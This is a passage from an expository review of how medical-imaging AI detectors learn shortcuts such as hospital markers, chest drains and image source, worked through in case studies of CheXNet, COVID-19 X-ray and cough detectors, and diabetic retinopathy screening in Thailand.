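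The comparison used 420 other images from the NIH collection, which four Stanford radiologists labelled independently. The researchers scored each of the five sets of labels (four from radiologists and one from CheXNet) against each of the other four, so disagreeing with CheXNet lowered a radiologist's score. No follow-up or further examination confirmed which patients had pneumonia.

The score was F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

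F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

CheXNet averaged 0.435 out of a possible 1 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best radiologist scored 0.442. Scores this low would be expected if the radiologists often disagreed and no independent test showed who was right.

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated that CheXNet's lead over the radiologists was statistically significant. Their calculation accounted for random variation in the choice of X-rays but not in the choice of radiologists, and both matter with four radiologists and about 60 pneumonia cases. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, read the radiologists' results off the published graph and estimated a combined AUC of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.83), compared with 0.77 for CheXNet. They called the evidence for a difference "not compelling" and pointed out that Rajpurkar's group had switched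 its main measure to F1 in a later version of the CheXNet paper.

*AI-Driven Thoracic X-ray Diagnostics* reports an AUC for pneumonia of 0.851 for the successor program, CheXNeXt, and 0.823 for radiologists, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. These programs plausibly read NIH images about as well as radiologists, but it has not been established that they read them better. CheXNet's test was also internal, so it gave no information about performance at other hospitals.

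### One detector, three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues built a copy of CheXNet and trained it on different combinations of data. They had 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Average age | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

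The team trained one version of the detector on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The team kept all the Indiana images for external validation. This design gave five comparisons between an internal test and an external one.

| Trained on | AUC, internal test | AUC, external test | Statistically significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 (Indiana) | No |
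| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 (Indiana) | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) | Yes |

The external score was lower in all five comparisons, but only three of the drops were too large to attribute to chance. The other two results offer little reassurance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The confidence interval for the NIH detector at Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so a drop as large as the one at Mount Sinai could have gone unnoticed.

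Ordinary overfitting does not explain the drops. It would have lowered the internal scores too, and the team guarded against it by stopping training when performance on the tuning images stopped improving.

The 0.931 in the last row is the most misleading internal result, because on its own it makes the detector trained on pooled data from two hospitals look excellent. At Indiana, with a threshold low enough to catch 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases, the detector also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 other X-rays. Its specificity was 23%, compared with 71% in the internal test at the same sensitivity.

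The extra training images from pooling may still have helped a little, since the pooled detector's 0.815 was the highest of the three scores at Indiana. But the internal test was a very poor predictor of how the detector would do elsewhere.

The internal results already contained a sign of trouble. The joint detector's AUC was 0.931 when Zech and colleagues tested it on patients from both hospitals together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the detectors trained at one hospital.

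### A ranking that ignores the X-ray

After outside reviewers commented on the analysis, the team added a baseline that did not use the images. It gave each X-ray the average pneumonia rate of its hospital system, so every Mount Sinai X-ray got the same high score and every NIH X-ray got the same low score. Its AUC on the mixed test set was 0.861, higher than that of any detector within a single hospital.

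The published results imply roughly the following numbers in that test set.

| Test X-rays | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 3,000 | 5,388 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |

A test that flagged every X-ray from Mount Sinai and no others would catch 3,000 of the 3,265 pneumonia cases, a true positive rate (sensitivity) of 91.9%. It would also flag 5,388 of the 27,185 X-rays without pneumonia, a false positive rate (1 − specificity) of 19.8%.

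To get the AUC, compare a random pneumonia case with a random case without pneumonia, and count a tie as half. The pneumonia case scores higher if it comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from NIH. The two tie if they come from the same hospital. Adding the chance of a higher score to half the chance of a tie gives a simple formula for any test with only two possible scores:

AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) ÷ 2

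AUC = (1 + 0.919 − 0.198) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.86

The same counts can account for the joint detector's 0.931. If every pneumonia case is paired with every case without pneumonia, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH in about 73.7% of the pairs. Both cases are from Mount Sinai in 18.2% of pairs and both are from NIH in 6.5%. In the remaining 1.6%, the pneumonia case is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai.

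Now imagine a program that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and sorts the X-rays within each hospital exactly as well as the joint detector did. It would get all of the 73.7% right and all of the 1.6% wrong:

0.737 + (0.182 × 0.805) + (0.065 × 0.733) ≈ 0.931

This matches the joint detector's actual score of 0.931. Other rankings could produce the same score, so the match does not prove that the network sorted patients this way. But it shows that the detector could have reached that score without detecting pneumonia any better than it did within each hospital.

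Developers need only the label counts from each source to calculate such a baseline, and those who pooled images for COVID-19 detectors two years later could have used one too.

### Markers, scanners and image edges

The joint detector received only the image, so it could rank patients by hospital only if the image showed which hospital it came from. To test this, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the image. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (over 99.9% of each), and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

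Metal markers were among the model's strongest cues for identifying the hospital. Technicians place them on the patient to show which side is left or right, and hospitals use different ones. Cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The team suspected that this was due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

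A detector built and used at a single hospital can also base its guesses on where an X-ray was taken. Another network sorted portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency images, and made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common in the inpatients (41.1%) than in the emergency patients (32.8%), so recognising the department would help a detector guess who had it. The researchers learned why the task was so easy only after they looked through the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text on them.

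*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay by a member of the team, uses heatmaps to show how such cues affected individual predictions. A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it raised or lowered the score. The detector gave one patient with signs of pneumonia in the right lung a predicted risk of 5%, higher than for about 97% of the collection. It was right to rank this patient high, but the lower edges of the image had raised the score most, and the most suspicious parts of the lung had lowered it.

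On other images, the printed word "PORTABLE" raised the score. Technicians use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and these patients have pneumonia more often, at other hospitals too. A detector that relied on whether a scan was portable might perform fairly well in external validation. It would still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows that the patient is too ill to get up and wants to know what is in the lungs.

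### Changing the pneumonia rate on purpose

A network can recognise a hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia detector used that information. Zech and colleagues tested whether it did by changing how much the hospital revealed about the diagnosis. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals, and trained a detector on each set.

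| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, a patient's hospital gave no information about the diagnosis, and the detector did about as well at Indiana as in the internal test. As the rates became more uneven, in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. By the formula above, ranking patients by hospital alone would score 0.5 in the equal set and about 0.76 in the most uneven ones.

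The rise in the internal score from 0.739 to 0.899 is well established, because the two confidence intervals are far apart. The fall at Indiana from 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) to 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) is less certain, because the intervals overlap. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that uneven data inflate internal test scores, but weaker evidence that they make the detector itself worse.

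The Mount Sinai software labeled an X-ray as pneumonia even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two systems. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the study, reports that on 122 test reports the software found 34 of 41 pneumonia mentions and wrongly flagged seven other reports. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all those from Indiana were of outpatients. The gap between the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% therefore reflects both sicker patients and looser labels, in unknown proportions.

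A network can exploit a hospital's labelling habits as easily as its patients' illnesses, so the shortcut works whatever caused the gap. But the cause affects how to interpret the external results. Some of the drop in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai may come from a disagreement about what counts as pneumonia, rather than from a failure to detect it. The team also didn't fix an analysis plan in advance, and tested everything on stored images.

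### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The copy of CheXNet also had a shortcut that did not depend on the hospital. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which can be much more obvious on an X-ray than the collapse. A network meant to find collapsed lungs may therefore learn to find drains.

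In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the detector's mistakes. The review found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the NIH test set | AUC | Positive predictive value |
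|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are being treated. The detector did worst on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal. This didn't show in the overall figure of 0.87 because four in five of the cases behind it had a drain. In an emergency department, where new patients arrive without drains, such a detector might well miss the people who most need help.

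External validation could easily miss the problem, because doctors at other hospitals use drains too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in CheXpert, a collection of Stanford X-rays, where the AUC was 0.85 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. To expose the shortcut, researchers have to label which images show drains and score the untreated patients separately.

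Developers can also avoid building a detector that finds chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs. The detector in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) did about as well on images without chest tubes as on the whole test set, while the AUC of the other models compared fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. The researchers then ran it on 20,000 X-ray studies, used software to read the radiologists' reports, and looked for cases where the two disagreed. A radiologist confirmed nine collapsed lungs that the reports had not mentioned. That is a small number for 20,000 studies, but a program that relied on chest tubes would probably have missed these patients.

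The gap in AUC between images with and without chest drains may be smaller in newer networks, although the evidence is hard to interpret. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a network trained on both X-rays and written reports. On NIH images, its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Each group included people with and without a collapsed lung, but everyone in the first group had a drain and no one in the second did. Drains therefore could not help the network rank people within either group, so the small gap does not rule out that it uses them as a shortcut.

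The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had assigned them for patients without a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain". The network was overconfident in both groups, so its predicted risks would have misled a doctor even where it ranked patients well.

### NIH-trained networks at Stanford and in Hanoi

More recent networks trained on the NIH images have performed better at new hospitals in one respect and very badly in another. In the preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two such networks. One had the same 121-layer design as CheXNet, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. They tested both on 21,834 NIH X-rays from new patients, 720 from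 Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Panels of three or five radiologists had agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays.

The networks still ranked patients fairly well. For the 121-layer network, the average AUC over eight findings was 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. Over the ten findings that could be compared in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The transformer's results followed the same pattern. The rise may come from errors in the NIH labels, which software produced, rather than from better reading of Vietnamese X-rays. A correct prediction lowers a network's score when the label is wrong.

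Chapagai and colleagues used NIH images to choose a threshold for each finding. They kept the same thresholds at the new hospitals, where they did not work nearly as well.

| Finding | Network | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 121-layer | 42.4% | 0.8% (Stanford) |
| Enlarged heart | 121-layer | 40.9% | 13.6% (Stanford) |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | Transformer | 49.5% | 70.0% (Stanford) |
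| Fibrosis (scarring) | Transformer | 20.2% | 44.7% (Hanoi) |

The 121-layer network flagged one of Stanford's 121 X-rays with edema, a sensitivity of 0.8%, and the transformer flagged none. Yet the 121-layer network's AUC for edema there was 0.83. This can happen if all patients' scores fall at a new hospital, because those with edema can still rank near the top while almost everyone is below the old threshold.

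Because the ranking of patients still holds, staff can fix the problem fairly simply by choosing new thresholds on a sample of their own labelled patients, as the English mammography team had to do. Retraining on local images may also help. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of chest X-rays in Thailand, cites earlier work by the same group in which adapting a detector to Thai patients closed much of the performance gap.

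### Heatmaps as a safeguard

Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether heatmaps could warn a doctor about individual mistakes. Developers often display a heatmap beside each prediction, hoping the doctor will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. Such warnings would have been useful, because 47% to 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital.

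The researchers scored each heatmap's focus on the chest by dividing the share of its colouring inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. An evenly coloured heatmap would score 1. If markers and image edges caused the false alarms, the heatmaps for false alarms should have scored lower than those for correct findings.

In general, the heatmap measure did not distinguish correct findings from false ones. For the 121-layer network, both typically scored about 1.6. The team then built an error detector from the network's own confidence, mainly how far a score lay from its threshold, and added the heatmap measure to it. They could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the error detector's AUC at any of the hospitals. For the 121-layer network in Hanoi, adding the measure made the error detector worse. The detector used a rule learned at NIH, where findings with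 more concentrated heatmaps were wrong slightly more often, but in Hanoi such findings were right more often.

Confidence alone was a better guide to false alarms than heatmap concentration, though still a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the 121-layer network's flagged findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%.

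This kind of network adds up evidence from every part of the image to get its score, and the heatmap shows where that evidence was. The heatmap therefore can't serve as an independent check on the score. When the network mistakes something in the lung for disease, the heatmap will highlight the lung, just as it would for a correct finding.

The study tested only one way of summarising a heatmap and did not ask radiologists to use heatmaps, so a trained reader might still notice things that the measure missed. Its results also do not contradict the experience of the Mount Sinai team, which used heatmaps to find cues that a detector had picked up across many images, such as metal markers and portable scanners. That is an easier task than deciding whether to believe one prediction about one patient.

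## COVID-19 detectors trained during the pandemic

In 2020, two years after Zech and colleagues showed that a pneumonia detector can learn to recognise hospitals, researchers around the world rushed to build detectors for COVID-19, a new cause of pneumonia. The standard test, PCR, detects the virus's genetic material on a swab, but many hospitals did not have enough tests, and doctors suspected that some negative results were wrong. Chest X-rays are quick and cheap, so a program that could spot COVID-19 on them seemed useful. Two European radiology societies strongly advised against using X-rays as a first-line test, according to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, but by October researchers had described more than 300 programs for reading X-rays or CT scans.

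### Positive cases from one source, negative cases from another

Developers had plenty of X-rays from people without COVID-19, because they could use collections that predate the disease, such as the NIH's ChestX-ray14. X-rays from people with COVID-19 were scarce. Many developers took them from a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. The repository's organisers had gathered the images from figures in scientific papers and from other websites.

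In a dataset built this way, an image's source reveals the diagnosis. Anything that distinguishes the published figures from the NIH images, such as an arrow an author drew on a lung, also distinguishes the COVID-19 cases from the others. Flagging every image from the source of the COVID-19 cases would give an AUC of 1, compared with 0.861 for predicting from the hospital alone in the pooled pneumonia data.

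DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated how much these programs depended on the source of the X-rays. Developers had generally published instructions for building their networks but not the networks themselves, and the same instructions can produce different networks because training involves chance. The University of Washington team therefore built and tested hundreds of networks of the same kind, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their main design was the 121-layer one used for CheXNet.

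One study combined four public collections into two datasets. The first followed the usual practice. The second was meant to be fairer, because its positive and negative cases came from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, and were published by the same research team. However, the negative cases were older and all came from one hospital.

| Dataset | Collection | X-rays | Patients | AP views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
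| GitHub–NIH | Negative: ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 40% |
| | Positive: GitHub-COVID | 408 | 262 | 26% |
| Valencia | Negative: PadChest | 96,270 | 63,939 | 4.7% |
| | Positive: BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,015 | 58.1% |

In an AP view, the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back. Technicians normally prefer the opposite direction and use AP views mainly for patients who are too ill to move.

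The networks were almost perfect on held-out images from their own dataset and much worse on images from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. They also write that the network trained on the GitHub–NIH images lost half its performance. The first pair of figures presumably belongs to that network, because it is a loss of 47% when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, while the second is a loss of 60%.

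The result for the Valencia network surprised the team, who had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that Pedrosa and colleagues also found high scores when the training and test images came from the same COVID-19 dataset, and much lower scores when they came from different ones.

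### Side markers and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, to find out what the networks were responding to. To make one, a computer gradually blends a negative X-ray into the patient's own and records how strongly each pixel affects the score at each step. It repeats this with many negative X-rays and averages the results.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should, but others highlighted the markers that show left and right, arrows found only in the GitHub images, or the edges of the picture. In one positive X-ray, the bottom corners influenced the score most. The diaphragm and the outline of the heart also raised or lowered scores, although radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19.

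Besides using these maps, the team trained two networks to alter X-rays. One turned negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the other did the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which pushed the first two to reproduce any feature that separated positive from negative X-rays. The training also required that altering an image and then altering it back restore the original, which discouraged needless changes.

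To make a negative X-ray look positive, the image-altering networks whitened both lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. But they also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness at the borders. The detectors reliably put the altered images in the opposite class, so they must have relied mostly on features that the alterations had changed. This experiment could not show whether the white lungs or the markers influenced the detectors more.

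The team then edited single features by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive ones. The published scores, converted to probabilities, were as follows.

| Edit | Predicted chance of COVID-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray given a positive one's marker | 1 in a million | 50% |
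| Positive X-ray given a negative one's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray with the shoulders moved up | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

As a control, the team made each kind of edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. No more than four of the 1,000 had a larger effect than the real edit. The marker and the shoulders clearly influenced the network, but in two of the three examples the classification would have stayed the same at any ordinary threshold. The network combined several cues, and no single cue determined the result in every case.

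### Simpler networks and stricter labels

A network's performance can fall on new data for reasons other than shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. To check whether large networks were especially prone to learning accidental differences, they tried a smaller, older network and a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features. The gap between internal and external scores did not shrink. Their main network predicted 14 findings besides COVID-19, but training it on COVID-19 alone did not help either.

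Another possible explanation was that the "COVID-19" label meant different things in the two datasets. An author who chooses an X-ray for a paper probably wants the disease to be visible. The Valencia labels came from PCR or antibody tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. A network that had correctly learned to detect white patches would miss many of the Valencia cases. The team relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

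Shortcuts are the best explanation for most of the drop. Spectrum bias could still explain some of it, because X-rays in papers may show more striking disease than those in which a radiologist merely noted something. But striking cases should have been easier for the network trained in Valencia, and it did badly on them too.

### Shortcuts that pass external validation

Like chest drains, some COVID-19 shortcuts could work at other hospitals. If men at two hospitals are more likely than women to have COVID-19, a network that recognises a patient's sex can raise its score at both without detecting anything in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise sex, or to tell AP views from the usual kind, had AUCs of at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. They also noticed that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so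 relying on the shoulders could have helped a network in both.

The external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore still be too high. The team concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but no experiment measured that share directly.

A shortcut also has to point the same way in both places, and the direction of the X-rays is an example of one that did not. In Valencia, AP views were much more common among positive cases, so a test that simply flagged them would do fairly well:

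AUC = (1 + 0.581 − 0.047) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.77

In the GitHub–NIH dataset, AP views were less common in the positive collection than in the negative one, and the same test would do worse than guessing:

AUC = (1 + 0.26 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.43

A network that had learned this shortcut from one dataset would have scored worse on the other because of it. The view may therefore help explain why the scores fell, but not why they stayed above 0.5.

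Physics World reports that Janizek and DeGrave advised researchers to collect both positive and negative cases from each hospital. A case's hospital then no longer reveals the diagnosis, although hospitals may still handle positive and negative patients differently.

Researchers can also check a dataset before training a detector on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative cases, the property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the cases in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, the project that supplied the positive cases from Valencia, which suggests that pairing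 its images with another collection caused at least some of the problem. The method can find only shortcuts that involve the properties researchers choose to test.

### The Cambridge review of 62 papers

In a systematic review led by the University of Cambridge, Michael Roberts and colleagues examined how widespread such problems were. The review covered papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays or CT scans, or to predict how ill patients would become.

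| Stage of the review | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant on full reading | 320 |
| Methods described well enough for detailed review | 62 |
| Judged to be of potential clinical use | 0 |

After the first screening, the reviewers excluded the most papers for poor documentation rather than poor results. Of the 215 deep-learning papers that failed at this stage, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final network, and 58% did not explain how they prepared the images. Some of these papers had appeared in leading journals, and the reviewers acknowledged that a few of the programs might have been good.

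The 62 remaining papers often reported excellent results. For X-rays, the better-performing network designs had accuracies between 88% and 99%. But Roberts and colleagues found serious weaknesses in the evidence for these results.

| Weakness | Papers, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one respect | 55 |
| Internal test only | 48 |
| High risk of bias in the choice of patients | 45 |
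| Pneumonia cases from young children in the comparison group | 16 |

Developers took their comparison group from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays from children between one and five years old, often without mentioning the ages. Their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a program could score well by telling small children from adults, which is much easier than recognising COVID-19.

The reviewers could not count duplicated images, but they described how duplicates arose. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and nobody confirmed that the patients had COVID-19. Developers merged collections and released the result under a new name, and others then merged it again, creating what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets". One of these combined several collections, and its makers did not realise that one collection already contained another. The same X-ray could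 therefore end up in both the training and test images. One group reported validating its model externally on a collection that included the model's training data.

Small datasets made the problem worse. Of the 32 diagnostic programs with clearly reported dataset sizes, 19 were developed on fewer than 2,000 images, and only six were tested on more than 1,000. Many groups also competed for the best score on the same public images. Even if each group avoided overfitting, the field could still select programs that happened to suit those images.

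Roberts and colleagues assessed papers without running the programs they described. A high risk of bias means that readers cannot trust a reported score, but the program might still work. DeGrave's team ran only networks it had built itself, and tested them on stored images. Neither study followed a detector in use at a hospital or reported a patient harmed by one.

*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a 2025 review, still cites AUCs of up to 0.95 for COVID-19 imaging, with sensitivity and specificity above 90%. The GitHub–NIH network scored higher on its own dataset, so such figures mean little unless the source of the test images is known.

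### Coughs and a sentence about tea

Other researchers tried to detect COVID-19 by sound, which would have let anyone with a smartphone test themselves at home. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers that reported promising results, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They then ran a much larger study as part of the British government's response to the pandemic, and fixed the analysis plan in advance.

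Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 volunteers recorded themselves coughing, breathing out sharply and reading "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". All had recently taken a PCR test, and 23,514 tested positive. Some volunteers came from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of people in England. Others came from NHS Test and Trace, where most people got tested because they felt ill.

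Because of this recruitment, the correlation between infection and symptoms was 0.66 in the study, compared with 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. A program could therefore do well by recognising people who sounded ill, whatever the cause.

When Coppock and colleagues divided the volunteers at random into training and test groups, their best network had an AUC of 0.846. They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched one to one by sex, ten-year age group, recruitment channel and reported symptoms, such as coughs and sore throats. The AUC fell to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644) on this set and was 0.621 on a similar set of people who had joined later. Training on matched volunteers barely changed the results.

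The network's remaining AUC of 0.619 does not establish that it learned a faint sound peculiar to COVID-19, though it may have. In one exploratory analysis, the team replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should have removed any such sound. A simpler program's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance, so background noise or unreported symptoms may have contributed. The team called this evidence inconclusive.

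Matching prevents a detector from using coughs to identify COVID-19, even though the disease does cause them. But people already know whether they have a cough, so the useful comparison is with a questionnaire. Coppock and colleagues selected recordings to imitate the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recording | 0.733 |
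| Symptoms, age and other personal details | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

The questionnaire did slightly better than the recording. Asking only whether the person had any symptoms would score (1 + 0.65 − 0.20) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.73 in this group, about the same as the network.

The team repeated the comparison on recordings that another group had collected. The questionnaire scored 0.81, the team's own network 0.68 and the other group's network 0.66. *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021), an early voice study, had already reported a similar result, with an average accuracy of 80% from recordings and 83% from six questions about symptoms.

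Adding the recording to the questionnaire did raise the AUC by 0.03, more than chance would explain. To judge whether such a gain would be worth having, Coppock and colleagues weighed the infections that a test prevents against the cost of isolating people. In the simplest version of their calculation, every infected person whom the test flags isolates and infects nobody, and a negative result does not make anyone less careful:

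Net benefit per test = prevalence × sensitivity × (R − c) − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × c

Here R is the number of people an infected person would infect if not isolated, and c is the harm of isolating one person, measured in infections. The single question about symptoms has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. If 2% of people are infected, R is 1 and c is 0.02, the question has a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 9 infections per 1,000 people. If c is 0.2 instead, the harm of isolating uninfected people outweighs the benefit, and the net loss is equivalent to about 29 infections per 1,000 people.

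On this measure, adding the recording helped at some values of prevalence, R and c and made things worse at others. The calculation used simulated populations, and the volunteers already had their PCR results, so the network did not affect whether anyone isolated.

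## Diabetic eye disease screening in Thailand, the United States and England

Unlike the cough detector, some detectors for diabetic eye disease have affected patients' care. Nurses in Thailand have used one to decide which patients needed to see a specialist.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two, and trained graders check the photographs for signs of disease. One tiny bulge in a vessel or one spot of bleeding is enough for a grade of "mild". The higher grades are moderate, severe and proliferative. Fragile new vessels grow in the proliferative grade. Graders also look for swelling near the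 centre of the retina, which threatens sight at any grade.

Many programmes send patients to a specialist only if they have at least moderate retinopathy or signs of this swelling. Such disease is called referable. Programmes set different thresholds for referral, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Google's detector and the Thai photographs

In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a neural network trained on more than 128,000 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that the network's sensitivity for referable retinopathy was above 96% and its specificity above 93% on two independent sets of photographs. Individual ophthalmologists did about as well or slightly worse.

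Thailand was an obvious place to use such a network because it had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and half of the ophthalmologists practised in Bangkok. A national screening programme had begun in 2013, but it reached fewer than half of the people with diabetes each year, partly because there were too few trained graders.

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested Google's algorithm on 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai programme (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). They compared it with the programme's graders, who were ophthalmologists in some regions and nurses or technicians in others.

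| Moderate or worse retinopathy | Algorithm | Thai graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.8% | 73.4% |
| Specificity | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 93.4% | 95.9% |

The figures needed adjusting because a panel of retina specialists had reviewed mainly the photographs on which the algorithm and the grader disagreed, so it usually did not see photographs in which both had missed the disease. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues therefore had the panel review a random 5% of the cases on which the two agreed, and extrapolated from the results.

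When most people are healthy, mistakes shared by the algorithm and the grader can make the algorithm's sensitivity look much higher than it is. About 12% of the photographs showed referable disease. If the algorithm and the grader had both missed disease in only 2% of the others, the algorithm's true sensitivity would be about 85% instead of 97%.

Even after the adjustment, the algorithm found far more disease than the graders did. Of 602 photographs with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous cases, it would have failed to refer 20, while the graders failed to refer 73.

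However, all these figures leave out 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%), which the grader, the algorithm or both had classed as too poor to grade. A clinic would still have to decide what to do about those patients. When the algorithm and a grader disagreed about whether a photograph was readable, specialists agreed with the algorithm's rating 71% of the time in the sample they reviewed. But Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out the unreadable photographs might have inflated the algorithm's performance.

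### Rejected photographs in eleven clinics

Google then put the system into Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at eleven clinics used it. The researchers observed eye screenings and interviewed the nurses over eight months.

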